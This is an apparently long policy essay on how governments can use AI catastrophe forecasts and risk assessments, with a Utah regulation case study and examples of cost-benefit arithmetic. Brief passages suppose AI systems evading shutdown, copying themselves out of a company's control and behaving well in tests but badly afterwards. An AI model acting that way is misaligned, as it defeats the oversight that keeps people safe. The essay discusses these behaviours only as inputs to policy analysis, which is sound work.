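The EPA's assessors could count tumours in rats and cancers among exposed workers. Nobody has comparable data on a catastrophe caused by AI, so most estimates come from asking people. These estimates are standalone probabilities, meaning they give the likelihood of the catastrophe but not the effect of any particular policy.

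### How far apart the estimates are

Some of the most careful estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held for 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI or another possible threat to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

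The institute tried again in spring 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their forecasts. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The starting medians differed by a factor of 250. The concerned participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community, so their median doesn't show what AI experts in general believe.

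The two exercises also covered different outcomes. The tournament figures above are for extinction, while the 2023 study covered "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse with no recovery, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which AI systems run the world and people live comfortably under them, which some people would also call a catastrophe. The choice of definition can change the estimate a lot. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, over five times their figure for extinction.

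The deadline matters at least as much. When the institute asked the 2023 groups about the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. So a good part of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous. A regulator writing a law for the next decade needs to know when, but these forecasts, all from 2022 and 2023, predate most of the AI systems the law would cover.

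### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials shouldn't rely on any of these figures, though they don't object to people making such forecasts privately or as research. They argue that a government has to justify its decisions to the people those decisions burden, and that a forecaster can draw that justification only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

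Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from the records of similar drivers. An estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it.

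A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI has no equivalent. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show how likely people are to lose control of it. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast between the probability that a bridge collapses and someone's 15% estimate of the chance of doom, although it supports putting numbers on uncertainty in general.

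That leaves judgment as the basis for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons tournament participants gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anybody might engage in, with no quantitative models behind it. Such estimates can also depend heavily on the form of the question. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

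Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained probability for a rare event. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they predict, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this habit changes only one forecast in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling which forecaster is better with 95% confidence would require about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score, both standard rules for grading forecasts.

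In this thought experiment, though, the two forecasters predict different events, so luck can hide the difference in their skill. If both instead answered the same questions, each about an event with a true probability between 0 and 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. The forecaster who always says 1% would expect ten of the events to happen, and only about five would. That is a lot of questions, but not an impossible number. A more serious difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at predicting elections, or even unlikely coups, may not carry over to AI.

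The tournament's early results support this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so a regulator can't use the scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

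Waiting won't settle the disagreement either, because humanity's survival to 2100 is only about 1.03 times as probable on the lower estimate as on the higher one. Scott Alexander made this point in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, some of the tournament's organisers, had already called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" in a field where feedback is so slow.

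Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to avoid very low numbers, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The point about who becomes a forecaster seems fair, but the point about scoring is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or almost nothing gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the number an official needs to compare expected costs and benefits.

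### If nobody knows, what should officials assume?

Forecasters have replied that officials will use some estimate anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is a rough probability. As evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate risk, they cite Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But without the number, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

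Numbers also make it easier to see opinion change. Between mid-December 2021 and 11 February 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus raised their probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% to 70%, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars but a less persuasive one for forecasting AI extinction, because the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks and forecasters could draw on a long history of invasions.

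The better reply is that not knowing the probability of catastrophe also means not knowing that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and they have no past cases or tested theory for that either. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions to justify their numbers first. That principle is respectable but political, and someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on everybody else could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies.

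Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He pictures a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might go by the visible faces and say 1/3.

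An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might have plenty of evidence or hardly any. The sceptics and the concerned group could agree on the evidence for a catastrophe, with a belief of 0.05% each, and differ only about the evidence against it. Asking experts for their belief and plausibility would help a regulator find out what the dispute is about, but would help less with a decision. One of Lohn's hypothetical experts has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, and a very expensive policy could look absurd at the first figure and essential at the second. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for the probability too, and accepts that belief and plausibility are no easier to estimate accurately.

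Treating any of these figures as a baseline risk raises another problem. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the 2023 study, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Their estimates therefore already included the effect of some kind of response. If a government relaxed because the estimates had fallen, it would remove part of the reason they fell. The Fifth Circuit's objection about respirators raised the same problem.

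### What the disagreement is worth in dollars

To see where the switching points for an AI policy might lie, treat the forecasts as baselines and make some further assumptions, all of them open to challenge:

- A catastrophe kills everyone in the United States, 340 million people, and officials value each death averted at $10 million. The loss is $3.4 quadrillion.
- The risk is the same every year for 75 years. A total risk of 0.1% is then about 0.0013% a year, and a total of 25% is about 0.38% a year.
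- The government can adopt a safety rule that costs $2 billion a year or a halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion a year.
- Each year's spending reduces only that year's risk.

To break even, the rule has to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 1.7 million, and the halt by about 1 in 3,400. These figures don't depend on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. The baseline probability still matters because it limits how much risk a policy can remove.

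| Estimate by 2100 | Expected loss per year | Share of the risk the rule must remove | Share the halt must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.1% | $45 billion | 4.4% | Over 100%, so never worth it |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $173 billion | 1.2% | Over 100%, so never worth it |
| AI experts, 3% | $1.4 trillion | 0.14% | 72% |
| Concerned group, 25% | $13 trillion | 0.015% | 7.7% |

If the rule removes 5% of the risk, everyone in the table should support it, despite the 250-fold disagreement. If it removes only 1%, the sceptics should oppose it, and so should the superforecasters, by a small margin. A low price therefore makes agreement much easier but doesn't guarantee it. A rule costing $100 million a year would have to remove only about 0.2% of the risk to satisfy the sceptics.

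The halt, by contrast, would be worth its cost only if the total risk by 2100 were above about 2.2%, even assuming it removed all of that risk. The superforecasters' median is below that and the AI experts' median is above it, so a government considering a halt has to ask who is right. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response. On these assumptions, that is true of a rule that removes 5% of the risk but not of the halt. The expected loss is about $270 billion a year at 1% and $7.8 trillion at 25%.

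An official who can't choose between the groups can end up closer to the concerned group's policy, even if she thinks that group is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned group is right and a 90% chance that the sceptics are. Her expected loss is about $1.3 trillion a year, nearly all of it from the concerned group's estimate, and a halt would be worthwhile if it removed three-quarters of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that expected-value calculations can let a poorly supported number dominate the result in this way.

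Using the groups' final medians instead of their first ones changes little, since the halt then breaks even at 9.9% for the concerned group and still never breaks even for the sceptics. The assumption of a constant yearly risk matters more and is more doubtful. If the concerned group's whole 25% fell within the next 20 years, a halt during those years would break even by removing only about 2% of the risk. None of these forecasts covers whether a halt would remove the risk or only postpone it.

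The price put on extinction is the most questionable input. Economists get a figure like $10 million per life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, such as $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. It doesn't follow that the US would pay $3.4 quadrillion to avoid everyone dying at once, and it couldn't, because that is more than a hundred times what its economy produces in a year.

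The calculation also leaves out most of the people who would die. If officials counted the whole world's population at the same value, the sceptics' expected loss would rise to about $1.1 trillion a year, and a halt that removed nearly all the risk would be worthwhile even for them if it still cost only $1 trillion. A worldwide halt would presumably cost more, and any halt would also give up whatever lives AI might have saved. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born. The loss then becomes so large that almost any policy with a tiny chance of helping passes the test, and the calculation can no longer distinguish good policies from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

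### Uses that don't require a policy

A standalone estimate can still rule out some policies. An official who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and the other assumptions above can reject the $1 trillion halt without estimating what it would achieve, because even eliminating the whole risk would be worth less than that. This is useful when nobody knows how well a policy would work. But the official has to be fairly confident in the estimate, because the most that eliminating the risk could be worth is $45 billion a year using the sceptics' estimate and $13 trillion a year using the concerned group's.

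Estimates can also direct attention and research money before anyone has a policy to propose. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity. The superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed greatly about the risk. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. They may have thought that AI risk was short of money compared with better-known dangers. The probability was therefore only part of their reasoning, which is appropriate because the value of research also depends on how much it can reduce the risk.

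Officials can also use these estimates to decide when to look for options that aren't on the list. Suppose the best proposed policy would remove 5% of the risk. The remaining expected loss would be about $43 billion a year on the sceptics' figures and $12 trillion on the concerned group's. Even on the sceptics' figures, a $100 million search would pay for itself if it had about a 2.3% chance of finding a free measure that cut the remaining expected loss by a tenth for one year. If officials only compared the listed options, they could identify the best one but wouldn't see how much risk would remain under all of them.

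Standalone estimates can also help officials choose what to monitor. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

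A regulator doesn't need the two groups to agree. In an illustration from the same study, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and otherwise it falls to 0.41%. The higher estimate is still far below the concerned group's, but it exceeds 2.2%, the level above which a fully effective halt is worth its cost. The study ranked questions by how much the answers would change people's beliefs, but a regulator would do better to rank them by whether the answers could change a decision.

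Narayanan and Kapoor accept a role for forecasts of this nearer kind, such as when AI will reach a given level of performance or how it will affect employment, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They warn that the meaning of a forecast depends on how the question defines its terms. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, which are weak evidence of what an AI could do outside an exam.

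The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates risk assessment from policy, much as the Red Book proposed. Governments set up the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report is meant to summarise the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. It describes safeguards and their limitations but does not recommend policies, and it reports experts' disagreement about loss of control without settling on a single probability. This suits a document meant for dozens of governments, which can accept the same account of the evidence even if they disagree about whether to license AI developers or leave them alone. A government that wants to know whether licensing would be worthwhile has to commission that analysis separately.

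## What would an AI risk assessment built around a real decision look like?

An analyst comparing AI policies first needs to find someone with the power to adopt one. At the end of 2026, several authorities in Europe and the United States have some power over advanced AI, but most can do little more than make companies disclose what they are doing.

### Who can decide what

The European Commission has the widest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and tell the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, have the model withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

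Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the plan and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

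The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same size thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must publish a plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't need an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature amended the original bill to resemble California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". A new state office can add reporting requirements.

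Both states forbid large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to work with outside auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

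Congress could change all of this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it unclear what Congress would do about AI and expected that the states might move faster.

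| Who decides | What they can decide | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether to evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model, or fine its provider | Any time since August 2026 | Whether the provider broke the rules, how dangerous the model is, and what a restriction would achieve |
| Illinois officials | Whether to seek penalties, and what changes to the law to recommend | Audits start in 2028; first report due by January 2029 | Whether companies follow their plans, and whether audits reveal anything new |
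| New York's new office | What else companies must report | From January 2027; first report due in 2028 | Which missing information would help officials act |
| Companies in the accord | Which auditors and standards to use | No legal deadline | Which tests find real problems |
| Congress | Whether to override state laws or set a minimum | The new Congress meets in January 2027 | What the state laws achieve, and what it costs companies to follow several |

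Most of these decisions concern how companies behave, and the harms they cover are much smaller than extinction. Illinois and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The forecasts of extinction by 2100 are of little use for estimating how often incidents of this size will happen.

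### A decision for Utah

An AI risk assessment could be built around Utah's decision on whether to regulate large developers. In 2026 state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required these developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since won a senate seat and plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

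Suppose an analyst has to advise Utah's legislators. They could impose no new duty, require self-reporting as in HB 286, require independent audits as in Illinois, or require a licence before a company releases a new model. The committee's seven Phase I questions might have these answers:

1. What is the problem, and what is its source? A company might build or release a model that contributes to a catastrophe, as Illinois and New York define it. Companies wouldn't bear all the harm, and they know far more about their models than officials do. Self-reporting mostly addresses the second of these causes.
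2. What could anyone do about it? Besides the four options, the state could let employees who report dangers sue if their employer punishes them, or ask companies to send Utah the reports they already write for other states.
3. Which assessments does the state need? It needs to know how companies behave now, how each option would change that, and what each would cost. The description of present conditions has to include other states' laws.
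4. Which other impacts matter? A licence could delay useful products, and detailed reports could expose trade secrets. At a debate in December, an industry representative warned that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported. Utah could also lose federal money. An executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
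5. How can officials use the assessments? Legislators need a comparison they can use when they vote. If they choose a licence, they also have to write down what would justify refusing one.
6. When must the assessments be ready? Utah's legislature meets for 45 days from January. Illinois companies won't need auditors until 2028, so legislators who vote in 2027 won't have any results from those audits.
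7. What money and staff will they take? A few analysts could probably compare the first three options in some weeks, using existing laws and interviews. To assess a licence, the state would also need people who understand how to test AI models.

The answer to the third question greatly affects the comparison. From 2028, every large developer that Illinois covers must publish its audit report, with redactions, and Utah's officials can read it for free. If Utah imposes no new duty, these companies will still face audits, and a separate Utah audit would mostly repeat the work. The same question about the baseline came up with respirators in the methylene chloride case.

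Illinois and New York, however, both exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. New York's office may share the reports with other governments but doesn't have to. So Utah could learn something from its own reporting requirement that it might not learn from other states.

A federal law that overrode the Illinois law and ended its audits would probably override a Utah audit requirement too. Utah's audits would be most useful if Illinois repealed its law or lost a court case that didn't affect Utah, and Utah legislators could add an audit requirement if that happened.

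Given these answers, self-reporting looks better than a separate audit requirement for Utah in 2027. Legislators could reconsider in 2029, when they will have seen a year of audits and the first Illinois report. Illinois had to decide without anyone else's audits to rely on, so the same facts about AI could support different choices in the two states.

### Which facts would change the ranking?

Some disputes about AI matter a lot to Utah's decision and others hardly matter.

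| Uncertain fact | Would it change the ranking? |
|---|---|
| Do companies follow their own safety plans? | Yes. If they already do, audits will prevent little harm. |
| Can tests before release identify dangerous models? | Yes. A licence is hardly worth the delay if officials can't tell which models to refuse. |
| Will serious harm come from models that companies use internally before release? | Yes. A licence for release would come too late, but reports on internal use might help. |
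| Could people get a similar model from somewhere else? | Yes for a licence, much less for reporting. |
| Is the chance of extinction by 2100 0.38% or 3%? | Probably not for self-reporting, if it is cheap and does some good. It could matter for a licence that delays every release. |
| Will AI match people at most work in 2030 or 2040? | Probably not, because legislators can amend the law every year. |

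The assessment should pay particular attention to how reliable the tests are. Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones (these figures are invented). Out of 100 models, the test flags 4 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones. An official who refuses a licence to every flagged model therefore blocks almost five safe models for each dangerous one. This policy is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 4.75 times as much harm, on average, as blocking a safe one. If the test wrongly flagged only 2% of safe models, the official would block about 2 of them, and the policy would be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did at least about half as much harm as blocking a safe one.

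So better tests could justify a licence even if nobody changed their mind about how common dangerous models are. A model might also behave well in the test and badly afterwards, in which case the 80% figure is too high.

The size of likely incidents matters as well. Suppose annual audits of ten companies cost a state in Illinois's position $3 million each, or $30 million a year. If an incident would do $1 billion of damage, just enough to count as catastrophic, the audits have to lower its yearly probability by 3 percentage points to break even. A reduction of 0.03 points is enough if the damage would be $100 billion. An analyst who knows only the probability of a "catastrophe", and not the distribution of sizes, can't tell which of these reductions is closer to what the audits need to achieve.

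### Open model weights and marginal risk

The US government has already carried out one comparison of this kind. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, to advise on what to do about powerful models whose weights are publicly available. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

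NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), compared three approaches. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. NTIA recommended monitoring because it thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to conclude that the government would never need them. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for action, and consider restrictions if the risks grew.

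This is close to what the 2009 committee wanted, because NTIA started from a policy question and reported what evidence might change its answer. But it didn't quantify how much each approach would reduce risk. Monitoring is also weaker here than for most chemicals, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If officials discover a danger after publication, they can only prevent the next release, so monitoring works only if officials identify the danger in a closed model before somebody publishes the weights of a similar one.

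To judge the risks, NTIA asked what open weights add to the risks from closed models and other existing technology. This addition is the marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). (Kapoor is also one of the critics who think extinction forecasts are too unreliable for policy.) An analyst who wants to know whether open models make phishing worse, for example, would go through these steps:

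1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Find out how common the threat is without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences, such as email filters, work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and his colleagues found that existing research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk. That doesn't mean the marginal risk was small.

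Critics of the test reply that small increments can add up. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model, and the government allows any release that adds no more than 10%. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, even though every release passed the test.

One solution is to keep the baseline fixed, as the Illinois and New York laws do for information. They exclude risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model these laws regulate. A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same instructions.

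But a fixed baseline can mislead an official deciding on a single release. If ten similar models are already available, blocking the eleventh may prevent almost no attacks, no matter how much the first ten increased the risk. The official should compare the risk with and without the eleventh model. A legislator considering a rule for all future models should instead compare the total risk with and without the rule. They need different baselines because they are choosing between different options.

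Since NTIA reported, President Trump has revoked Biden's order, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish weights. In January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. This weakens the case for restricting American companies alone, because people could use Chinese models instead. It doesn't show that open weights are safe, and it may strengthen the case for defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. The government has continued some of the monitoring; for example, a testing centre in the Department of Commerce evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025.

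### An instrument for scoring proposals

State legislators have hundreds of AI bills to read and can't commission a full assessment of each one. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, offer a quicker comparison. Their software reads a bill and scores how strongly it relates to five goals:

- safety and security
- national security
- civil and human rights
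- antitrust
- industrial policy, meaning the strength of the domestic AI economy

Each goal has a weighted list of topics. In the safety list, testing and evaluation has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. The software shows the scores on a five-axis chart, along with the passages of the bill that relate to each goal. A legislator could quickly see that one bill is mostly about testing and another mostly about jobs.

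The team built the instrument from 91 model policies and 24 interviews, each about half an hour long, with experts found through personal networks and referrals. They tested it on 883 US government documents from a Georgetown University database and spot-checked whether its classifications agreed with the database's tags. They also compared its output with that of commercial language models. These tests can show whether the software recognises what a bill is about, but not whether a bill with a high safety score would make anyone safer.

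Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument measures how well a policy's text matches a goal, and that users have to judge the policy's effectiveness themselves. Several experts warned them that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement as well as its wording, and one suggested adding enforcement to every list. Another thought the long lists might encourage legislators to intervene too much, since provisions can counteract each other.

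The weights are also hard to defend. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the team adjusted them partly using its analysis of the model policies. A topic can therefore get more weight because existing policies emphasise it. Even if Utah's whistleblower provision would uncover more dangerous conduct than a testing requirement, the testing requirement would still have the greater weight.

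The instrument could help with Phase I by finding provisions in other states' bills that Utah hasn't considered. It can't do Phase II because it doesn't compare outcomes with and without a bill.

### What the exercise misses

Utah, Illinois and the European Commission can't arrange an international pause in AI development on their own. If every authority compares only the options within its own power, perhaps nobody will ever assess a pause, even if it would reduce the risk more than all their options combined. The scoring instrument wouldn't reveal this gap either, because international collaboration was one of five goals the team left out to keep the project manageable.

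The 2009 committee would reply that the assessment should include such options anyway, as the committee did when it asked how to serve a need with the least total risk. A full draft of an international agreement to delay superintelligence already exists, so national governments could compare it with carrying on as they are. Utah's analyst could ask more narrowly whether each state option would make a later agreement easier. Audits might, because they would train people to inspect AI companies. But this reply doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for the larger assessment. A state legislature has little use for it, and a national government may not want to raise the subject.

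Other options are missing because nobody has worked them out. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. All four of Utah's options have this bias toward prevention. The Illinois law covers how each company would respond to an incident, but not whether the companies' plans would work together.

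Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to imagined emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but doesn't go on to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and other infrastructure, and government agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do, what would trigger it, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

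Nobody has tried this for AI. Mengesha's supporting examples come from nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure, where the people coordinating had decades to build trust. He also explains why such an option might stay off the agenda without anyone deliberately excluding it. Everyone would benefit a little from better preparation, but a few companies would pay most of the cost, so no one has a strong reason to draft the law. A wide search in Phase I could partly correct this if the analyst asks what would happen after each option failed. Utah could add a simple version to HB 286 by requiring companies to file emergency plans along with their safety plans.

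New models can make an assessment obsolete before anyone uses it. Carvão and colleagues write that traditional policy analysis assumes a well-defined problem, stable causes and identifiable alternatives, conditions they don't think AI meets. NTIA's report was less than six months old when Trump revoked the order behind it, and DeepSeek released its model the same day. Keith reported that Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposed three-year federal ban on state AI rules.

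An analyst can keep an assessment useful for longer by publishing the facts that would reverse its recommendation. If Utah's legislators know that a licence becomes worthwhile once tests wrongly flag less than a certain share of safe models, they can check that share each year without repeating the whole analysis. The laws also provide for some updating. Illinois companies must review their plans every year and publish a new report with each new or substantially modified model, and New York's office can change its reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

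This works when a new model changes a number in the comparison, but less well when the model creates a problem that none of the options addresses. For example, if the main danger came from models that companies never release, better data on pre-release tests wouldn't make a licensing scheme work, and the analyst would have to return to the first question and draw up a new list of options.

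## How can the effect of an AI policy on catastrophic risk be estimated?

Legislators choosing between an audit law and a licensing law need to know how much risk each would remove. Analysts can't observe the same country with and without a licensing law, and they can't compare the rate of AI catastrophes before and after one passes, because no AI catastrophe has happened. They have to estimate the effect indirectly, and the most important number in the estimate is usually someone's judgment.

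### Breaking a harm into steps

A causal risk model describes the path from a source of danger, such as an AI that can write malicious software, to an actual harm, and assigns a number to each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are necessary, because a path without numbers can't help anyone compare measures. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six kinds of catastrophe might unfold and lists measures that could help, such as checking customers' identities. An official could use these maps to find places to intervene, but not to decide which intervention is worth most.

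Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to add the numbers:

1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, the types of attacker, target and method they considered could combine in 560 ways, so analysts have to pick a few representative cases.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
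3. Estimate these factors without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose evidence about what AI systems can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm, with its uncertainty.

As an example with invented figures, suppose criminal groups attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Without AI, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. In each attempt, a group tries to get into a hospital's network with a deceptive email, which works 25% of the time, and through a flaw in the hospital's software, which works 20% of the time. The probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40%. A group that gets in has a 50% chance of spreading through the network unnoticed, and if it does, a 25% chance of locking files that the hospital can't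 restore. So 5% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and the 50 successful attacks cost $2 million each, or $100 million a year.

Now suppose AI attracts 20 more groups, lets every group make twice as many attempts, and writes emails that work half the time. There are 180 successful attacks, which cost $360 million. The marginal risk from AI is $260 million a year.

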